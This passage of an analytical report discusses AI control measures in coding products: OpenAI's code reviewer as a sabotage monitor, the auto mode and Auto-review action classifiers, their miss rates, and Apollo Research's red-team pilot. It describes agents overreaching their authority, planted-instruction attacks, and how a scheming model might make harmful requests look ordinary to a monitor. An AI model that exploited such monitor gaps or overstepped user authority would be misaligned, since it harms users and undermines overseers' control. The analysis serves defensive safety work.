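Switching downward could also improve quality, because models differ in which problems they solve. Zhou and colleagues' cascade beat the large model by 2.2 points, or about ten problems, because the small model solved some that the large one missed. Sometimes the large model seemed to have overcomplicated the repair. Zhou and colleagues ran each model only once per problem, so the gain may be chance. Even if it is real, a monitor designed to detect danger wouldn't be especially likely to flag those problems.

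An ordinary cascade can provide some safety when the cheap model is trusted and the larger one is not. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 62% of the easy problems and 36% of the medium ones, so with perfect checking roughly two in five problems would never reach the larger model. That would give the larger model fewer opportunities to cause harm and save the developer money. But the larger model would still receive the hardest problems, where sabotage may matter most, so its work would need a monitor.

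## OpenAI's code reviewer as both safety check and quality tool

OpenAI uses an automated reviewer to check the code that its engineers and models write, and also offers it to customers of its coding agent, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents the reviewer as a safety measure, meant to catch severe bugs and vulnerabilities that AI systems introduce "whether accidentally or intentionally". The paper describes it as an output monitor, one layer of defence alongside monitors that read a model's reasoning or check its actions before they run (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

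### From CriticGPT to a reviewer that runs the code

The research behind the reviewer goes back to CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained this model to point out problems in code so that the people who rate a model's answers during training could judge them more accurately. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

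Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was suited to simpler tasks and wasn't ready for practical use. Most later attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes), sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but many faults depend on code outside the diff.

*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own software. Suppose someone renames an internal notification from "completed" to "done". The new code compiles and the diff looks harmless, but another OpenAI service listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification.

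OpenAI's reviewer can read the whole repository. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it compares the stated purpose of a pull request with the actual changes, works through the code's dependencies, and runs the code and its tests. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

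In these comparisons, experienced engineers judged comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that even these engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when the code was not their own. She had sometimes thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour's work that it was right.

### When a comment is worth making

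A reviewer's precision is the share of its comments that identify real problems. Its recall is the share of real problems that it comments on. Suppose a set of changes contains 20 bugs. A cautious reviewer that makes 10 comments, 9 of them correct, has a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. An eager reviewer that makes 60 comments, 16 of them correct, has a precision of 27% and a recall of 80%.

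OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a slow or noisy tool. On GitHub, the reviewer reports only high-priority problems, labelled P0 and P1 (OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*). Users can change this balance with written instructions.

Trębacz and colleagues express the choice as a formula. The expected value of a comment is

P(correct) · S − V − P(incorrect) · F

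where S is the cost saved if the comment is right, V is the cost of having a person check it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when P(correct) is greater than (V + F)/(S + F).

For example, suppose a comment takes 15 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes on an unnecessary change. If a comment is 70% likely to identify a bug that would waste five hours, its expected value is 210 − 15 − 9 = 186 minutes. If the bug would waste only 20 minutes, the expected value is 14 − 15 − 9 = −10 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. The table shows how likely different problems must be for a comment to be worthwhile, using the same illustrative times.

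| Problem | Cost saved if the comment is right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake in private notes | 5 minutes | Never worth a comment |
| Small bug | 20 minutes | 90% |
| Serious bug | 5 hours | 14% |
| Sabotage with very large damage | 10,000 hours | 0.0075% |

### Why the training reward should be a different reviewer

OpenAI also uses automated checks as rewards when training Codex to write code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these checks should differ from the reviewer that customers use. Nobody has to read each objection during training, so a check can be over-sensitive in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. It can also use extra information about the task. The shipped reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted from incomplete specifications and changing conventions, and it has to keep the developer's trust.

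Using one verifier for both jobs could make it bad at both. If a model learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check, it may write overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. In a related result, Shum and colleagues found that two verifiers that were almost equally good at selecting code had very different effects when used as training rewards.

A control monitor needs the high recall of a training check, because one missed act of sabotage may do serious harm, but it has to work on the same ambiguous code as the shipped reviewer. OpenAI's decision to build two tools therefore suggests that a company would have to adjust either one before using it for control.

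### What happened in use

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Inside OpenAI, it was reviewing every pull request by the end of November, according to Trębacz. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in its cloud service. Of these comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive.

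These rates do not measure precision directly. A developer may postpone fixing a real bug, or accept a mistaken suggestion because Codex can make the change in a few minutes. The rates also leave out bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues add that fewer merged pull requests needed later bug fixes. That is closer to what a company wants to know, but they give no figure.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested the reviewer by reconstructing pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and running Codex on each one. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that in about 22% of the incidents, the engineers responsible agreed that Codex's comments would have made a difference. That was just over ten cases, so the test covered roughly 50 incidents. All of the changes had already passed review, so these comments added something to the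 existing process. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments, and the test did not include harmless changes, on which Codex might have raised false alarms.

OpenAI has since let teams give the reviewer their own rules, such as keeping customer data out of logs. In a test built from known violations and safe counterexamples, the reviewer found 98% of the problems it was supposed to find when it had these rules and 58.3% when it didn't (Srikanth). Much of what the default reviewer missed in this test therefore depended on local knowledge that a short instruction could supply. Broad instructions, however, produced unnecessary comments.

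A separate tool, Codex Security, looks for vulnerabilities. In 30 days of testing, it scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings (Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security*, 2026). It tries to confirm each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment before reporting it, which can raise precision without requiring the tool to ignore weak leads. False positives fell by more than half as OpenAI rescanned the same repositories (The Hacker News' *OpenAI Codex Security Scanned 1.2 Million Commits and Found 10,561 High-Severity Issues*, 2026). OpenAI now offers code review and security review as separate commands on GitHub (OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*).

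### Checking with a small budget

Checking code can take less computation than writing it, because the author model may have to search widely for a change that works, while the reviewer needs only one good reason to reject it. To test how much computation the reviewer needs, Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of reasoning.

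The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Extra reasoning mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. Recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and fell faster on Codex-written code as the token budget shrank. A company that reduces review to save money would therefore lose the most protection on the code its agents write.

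The test set contains only known problems, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, so it can't be used to check whether new findings from a longer review are correct. Recall on this set is also hard to interpret. Suppose the earlier model had found 60% of all serious bugs, and the new one finds 80% of those. Its recall on all serious bugs could be from 48% to 88%, depending on how many of the remaining bugs it finds. The test also leaves out bugs that both models tend to miss, which may be the most important ones for control.

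### Is review now the limit on software output?

A good automated reviewer is more useful if people cannot check code as fast as agents write it. At OpenAI, weekly pull requests more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, and Srikanth warns that review can quickly become the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, which covers a product its engineers built entirely with agents, describes human time and attention as their "one truly scarce resource".

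The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not reach the goal until the tenth month. By a conservative estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, AI use multiplied output per developer by about 1.5.

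| Measure | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The growth in volume and the falling share reviewed by a human imply that the number of pull requests no other person had reviewed rose about ninefold.

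As the company merged more code, it kept up with review by moving it to AI systems and, later, by approving some changes automatically. Human review still caused some delay. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss undetected defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Deliberate sabotage could also stay hidden for longer than their study could measure.

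Human review seems to be even rarer in public projects. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, estimates from a sample that 19.2% of Codex pull requests merged in autumn 2026 had a human reviewer other than the author. The figure was 28.6% in repositories that belonged to companies or had at least ten stars. Many of the other repositories may be personal projects where nobody would have reviewed the code anyway.

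In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. After adopting autocomplete and both local and remote agents, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

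Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work that AI does not replace, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard production function with this elasticity, if both inputs start with equal weight and human effort stays fixed, output is

Y = (½ · X⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

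where X is the amount of AI output relative to its starting level. Doubling X raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but they show why an improvement at the human stage may be worth more than another increase in the amount of code.

These results do not show that review is the main limit. Growth falls from 17.3 times for lines of code to 2.5 times for pull requests and 1.3 times for releases, so most of the drop happens before anyone opens a pull request, and many of the extra lines may have little value. Review happens between pull requests and releases, but so do decisions about what to ship and when.

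Automated review still probably helps companies, including AI companies, produce more software. OpenAI credits the reviewer with helping the Codex team move fast with greater confidence. OpenAI describes the tool as oversight, but it also speeds up work on an AI product, mainly by reducing the time people spend on supervision. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to build it anyway.

### How much it would help against deliberate sabotage

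All the measurements of OpenAI's reviewer come from ordinary work. It would probably catch some deliberate sabotage, because a flaw that exposes customer data can look the same whether a model added it on purpose or by accident. But the results don't measure how often it would catch sabotage, and Trębacz warned that relying on practical metrics could favour what is easy to measure over the worst cases.

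The preference for precision is a problem when the evidence of sabotage is weak. With the illustrative figures above, a comment about sabotage that could cause 10,000 hours of damage would be worth making even if it had only a one in 13,000 chance of being right. A developer who received such comments would see thousands of false alarms for each real case and would soon ignore them all. The formula calculates each comment's value separately, so it does not account for each false alarm making the developer less likely to check the next comment.

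A company could avoid this by sending the results to different people. The author would still see only confident findings. Weak signs of very serious harm would go to a small security team, which would investigate the most suspicious ones each day until it ran out of time. The underlying reviewer could stay the same, so most of the work on the product would carry over to control. Developers' patience would no longer limit how much sabotage the team caught, which would depend on how well the reviewer ranked suspicious changes.

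Letting code authors ignore comments is also less suitable for control. About half of the comments lead to no change, which is reasonable for ordinary bugs but risky if an untrusted model both wrote the code and responds to the comments. In July 2026, Srikanth still described the reviewer as an additional check and left enforcement to tests, branch protections and required approvals. That may have changed inside OpenAI. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) links to a September news report of an AI system that can stop a change. Blocking a change helps with control only if the untrusted model cannot remove the block, and a colleague's approval adds little if they do not examine the code.

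A more basic weakness is that the same model writes and reviews the code. If Codex were working against OpenAI, its reviewer might be too, so the reviewer does not count as a trusted model. Trębacz and colleagues check for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex-written and human-written pull requests. They consider the rates similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened. But the comparison does not provide much evidence about sabotage, because the reviewer would find fewer problems in Codex's code whether it missed flaws or Codex wrote better code. Having a trusted model or an independent person review a sample of the same pull requests would help distinguish these two explanations.

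Even a reviewer with low recall can expose a model that attempts sabotage repeatedly. If it has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. It would still miss any single attempt 70% of the time, and one missed attempt could be enough for a disaster. Catching an attempt also helps only if someone asks why the flaw was there, and developers using a quality tool usually fix the bug and move on. For control, the company would need to record serious findings, look for patterns across a model's work, and be ready to stop using the model.

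OpenAI could measure how useful the reviewer is for control by having a test team add deliberate flaws to realistic pull requests. It could then compare recall on these flaws with recall on accidental bugs of similar severity, at the false alarm rate developers already accept. If the difference were small, the product would already provide much of the protection needed from a control monitor against that kind of sabotage. If recall on the deliberate flaws were much lower, further gains in developer satisfaction would be weak evidence of improved safety.

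## Claude Code auto mode and Codex Auto-review: classifiers that replace permission prompts

OpenAI's code reviewer checks an agent's finished work, but some mistakes do damage as soon as a command runs. Coding agents have usually dealt with this by asking a person for permission first. In spring 2026, Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex. Both settings are action filters that answer most of these requests in the person's place.

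### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions tend to stop paying close attention to them, a problem both companies call fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work.

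A high approval rate does not prove people are careless. If 99% of requests are harmless, a careful person will approve about 99% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve out of habit or because they need to keep working.

Changes in behaviour over time are better evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period. Some of the rise could be justified trust, if reviewers learned that the agents' work was usually good, but that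 trust would not make their remaining checks more thorough.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch off the checks. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval.

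One way to reduce permission prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections it can reach. The agent can then work freely inside the sandbox. In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. But agents often need something outside the sandbox, and a person or an automated system has to decide whether to allow those requests.

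### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* pointed out at the feature's launch that ordinary permission prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode lets the task continue by sorting each action into one of three groups.

Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run immediately, and so do actions allowed by the user's narrow rules. Most edits to files in the project folder also run without a check, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. Auto mode suspends very broad user rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

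The classifier is itself a Claude model. Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and its current documentation gives Sonnet 5 as the default. The classifier is a monitor built as a two-stage cascade. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage gives it the same input again and has it reason carefully before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system uses reasoning only for the rest.

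In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the actions the agent had taken or proposed. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not mislead the classifier. It also removed the results of the agent's searches and commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions. When it included only the actions, the classifier missed fewer dangerous ones but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

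Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user has authorised. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent found a job with a similar name on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, unattended runs ended at this point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action does not run. The change helps long jobs finish, but it removes an obvious signal that an agent has repeatedly tried to exceed its authority.

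### How Auto-review decides

Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can edit project files and run local commands but cannot use the network. Actions within these limits need no approval. To go beyond them, for example to visit a new website or edit a file outside the project, the agent submits a request, which Auto-review sends to a separate Codex agent for review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

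Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer is separate from the main agent because the main agent's goal of completing the user's task creates pressure to treat a boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted.

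The reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. It reads the agent's visible messages and the relevant command outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. This should help it decide whether a job belongs to the user, but some of this material may contain misleading text.

If the reviewer refuses a request, the main agent must either switch to a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. The user can approve a single retry of one refused action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy does not allow users to override that kind of decision.

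| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that usually run without a check | Read-only actions and edits in the project folder | Actions permitted inside the sandbox |
| Checker | A Claude model that answers quickly, then reasons about doubtful cases | A separate Codex agent |
| Main information the checker receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The user's messages and the agent's actions, visible messages and command outputs |
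| Limit on repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Source code | Closed | Open |

Because auto mode's source code is closed, outside researchers have to test it from within Claude Code, as *Ajar* (2026) did in a comparison of agent defences. Anyone can read Auto-review's policy and code.

### What the error rates mean in use

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first two came from its employees' real work. The third consisted of synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

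| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% false negative rate on real overreaching actions is the most relevant measure of the remaining danger, but also the least precise. It represents about nine missed actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

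If auto mode checks 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, then at the March rates it catches about 8 of the 10 and misses about 2. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40 false alarms. So only about one block in six is correct, even though the false positive rate is very low.

This proportion depends heavily on how rare danger is:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
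|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

With 10 dangerous actions, the first stage alone would catch about 9 but raise about 850 false alarms. The second stage removes roughly 810 of those false alarms but misses one more dangerous action. That trade-off makes sense for a coding tool. A company worried about sabotage might care more about catching the extra action, but it could not expect engineers to accept having one in twelve harmless actions blocked.

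The software company Gusto, which uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so Gusto could have seen the same figure even if none of its agents had tried anything dangerous.

False alarms matter less because the agent can carry on after a block. In a session with 500 checked harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%, so few long tasks would finish if every block ended the session. In auto mode, the agent usually just has to try once more after a false alarm.

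### Auto-review's published results

OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three.

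Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, or 240 times as often. Almost all of the reduction comes from automatically approving requests, which cuts the number of interruptions from 720 to seven. The agent then recovers from some refusals, which cuts the number to three. The exact ratio depends on how a company configures its sandbox.

In a sample of real requests from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of those that OpenAI's users had approved. The remaining 0.9% only approximates the false alarm rate, because the users may have approved some actions they should have refused.

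The safety results come from tests that OpenAI ran on synthetic cases or benchmarks. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run outside code or send data out. The latter rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, but OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

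These figures cannot show which company's filter is better. Auto-review's 90.3% looks higher than the 83% implied by auto mode's false negative rate, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used 52 real ones. On Anthropic's synthetic data leaks, auto mode caught 94.3%. The false alarm rates are not comparable either, since Auto-review checks only requests to leave a sandbox. Tests by other groups have produced results ranging from no successful prompt injections against auto mode in 720 attempts, in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, to a miss rate far above Anthropic's own on deliberately ambiguous requests, as described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

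### People compared with the classifier

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a great improvement over having no checks but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviewed every action. In August, it published a study of how carefully people review actions.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect on the computer. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

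The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

People added very little to the classifier's protection. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it missed, so the commands that the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

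The study differed from ordinary work in two ways. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad approval, while developers may be more careful when a command could delete their own data. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas most of auto mode's known misses involved uncertainty about what the user had authorised, which a developer knows better than the classifier does. Given the large difference in results, auto mode is probably safer than habitual clicking, but the study provides little evidence about how it compares with careful review.

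It also measured only one purpose of a permission prompt. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission requests, or 300 out of 10,000. If only 10 of the 10,000 are dangerous, at least 290 of the rejections must have another reason, such as the agent taking the wrong approach. Auto mode loses these small corrections, though the user can still correct the agent when reviewing its plan or its finished work.

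Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This difference probably overstates the benefit of auto mode, because some people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make serious accidents more common in manual sessions even if both methods were equally safe. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who does this when working on live systems.

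### Apollo Research's pilot

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, look for weaknesses in it. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private.

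Apollo repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic fixed more than the particular cases Apollo had shown it. But the attacks were synthetic, so 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in ordinary use.

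Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes several design problems that came up in the pilot. A monitor can step in when the agent first writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Stepping in early causes more unnecessary blocks, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm. The monitor also needs a workable definition of consent for tasks that last hours or days, since the user cannot foresee every step at the start.

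### The claim that users ship 25% more

Anthropic reported in August that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It did not describe the comparison group or any adjustment for differences between users. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who turned it on may already have been more productive.

Self-selection alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose half of a company's developers ship 10 pull requests a month and the other half ship five. Two-thirds of the busier half and one-third of the other half turn on auto mode. Auto mode users then average 8.3 pull requests and everyone else averages 6.7, a 25% gap, even though auto mode has no effect on anyone in this example.

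This kind of selection is plausible because developers who use agents all day see the most prompts and have the most reason to switch to auto mode. They may also have work that divides easily into tasks for an agent. Comparing the same people before and after they switched would remove some of the bias, but people may turn on auto mode just as they start a large project, and the models were improving throughout 2026.

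A company could settle the question by randomly assigning some teams to auto mode and others to manual approval for a few months. Assigning whole teams would be better than assigning individuals, because one developer's extra pull requests create review work for colleagues. The company should count released features, later bug fixes, accidents and the hours people spend, as well as pull requests, because Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests grew far more than releases.

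A third set of teams could work without permission checks in an isolated environment. Comparing them with the auto mode teams would separate the effect of removing prompts from the effect of the classifier. This matters because many users had already turned off prompts, so for them auto mode adds a check and could slow their work slightly.

Anthropic could also have estimated auto mode's effect on output when it changed the default in August 2026, by giving the new setting to a random half of accounts first. Suppose 80% of those accounts then used auto mode, compared with 30% of the rest, and the group as a whole shipped 5% more pull requests per account. The new default would have led an extra 50% of the group to use auto mode, so the effect on those users would be about 5% divided by 0.5, or 10%. This assumes that the default affected output only by getting more people to use auto mode.

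### Where the time goes

Auto mode could still raise output a good deal, but mainly by letting agents work for longer without a person. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If an agent works for w minutes between interruptions and then waits d minutes for an answer, the share of time it spends working is

share of time working = w / (w + d)

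Suppose the agent used to work for five minutes at a time and then wait five minutes for a person to return, so it was working half the time. If it now works for 45 minutes between interruptions and the wait is the same, it works 90% of the time and finishes 1.8 times as much, though the quality of its work doesn't improve. The five-minute figures are illustrative, and someone who answers every prompt immediately would gain much less.

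The gain is greater at night, when an agent may have to wait until morning for approval. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had finished with three pull requests. He also runs three or four sessions at once during the day. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they show what is possible but not how common it is.

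Nuro uses these overnight runs for tasks with a measurable target, such as improving the scores of its driving software. The agent can tell from the score whether a change helped, so a person does not need to judge each attempt. Auto mode lets the run continue, but without a score to guide it, the agent might spend the night on changes that don't help.

Neither filter checks whether the agent's code is correct. An approved action runs just as it would if a person had approved it. To test a filter's effect directly, one could run agents on the same tasks in a disposable environment, with the filter and then with every action allowed, and compare success rates. Neither company's account includes such a test, and there is little reason to expect the filter to improve success rates much.

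Blocking a harmful action can still save a lot of work. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the commands. Preventing this accident helped capabilities research, even though it did not make the agent better at its task.

Commercial demand for this kind of filter did not depend on control research. The Nuro engineer had begun building his own version, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person, but he dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode. His example suggests that other companies would have built similar filters anyway, though perhaps later and with less testing.

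### From coding to other work

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that from the following week auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* already lists automatic approval as the default in one version of its browser tool, but advises users to watch closely when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

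The published evidence is weaker for these uses, because Anthropic's August figures apply only to Claude Code. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit to a file, but an office worker cannot recall an email once the recipient has read it. The classifier also has to judge different kinds of consent, such as whether an instruction to arrange a meeting permits the agent to tell a client why the last one was cancelled.

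Claude Duet, Anthropic's most independent assistant, can work on connected accounts while the user is away, but it needs the user's approval for payments, deletions and potentially sensitive messages. A separate automated check assesses whether each action matches what the user intended. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) adds that some actions, such as trading securities, remain forbidden even with approval. Asking only about the few most consequential actions may keep approval useful, since people are more likely to read a prompt they rarely see.

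### Protection against a scheming model

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a safeguard against scheming, in which a model hides its real goals while appearing to cooperate. Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox, and a scheming model might make a harmful request look ordinary. The researchers recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside it, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

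Anthropic describes auto mode a little more broadly, listing four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: excessive initiative, an honest mistake, instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of the model's own. The classifier blocks dangerous actions whatever the reason, but Anthropic tuned it for the first two because it had real examples of them. In March, Anthropic said it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

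Neither filter has yet met the standard of AI control, which depends on worst-case performance. The 17% miss rate is for agents that were trying to help and went too far, and even Apollo's harder test gives an average over one set of attacks.

Both systems still provide much of what a control monitor would need. They can stop many actions before they run, they keep the decision separate from the agent, and they limit repeated attempts. A company could use the same setup with a stricter policy or a different model as the checker. It would also want to investigate why an agent attempted a dangerous action, not just help it find another way to finish the task.

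Control research has already contributed to auto mode in a small way. Apollo's pilot included methods developed for testing control monitors, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier before making it the default. Trębacz and colleagues say they are considering AI control techniques, among other methods, for future tests of Auto-review. Such testing makes the filters safer and gives companies more confidence to leave their agents running.

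## Commercial guardrails and observability as a route to adopting control

Auto mode and Auto-review come built into coding agents. Companies that run agents from several suppliers, or build their own, also buy separate products to supervise them. The advisory firm Gartner (2026) expects spending on securing AI applications of all kinds to rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027. The segment closest to control is gateways, which sit between a company's AI systems and the models and tools they use. Gartner expects spending on gateways to rise from $251 million to $429 million over the same period.

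### What companies buy

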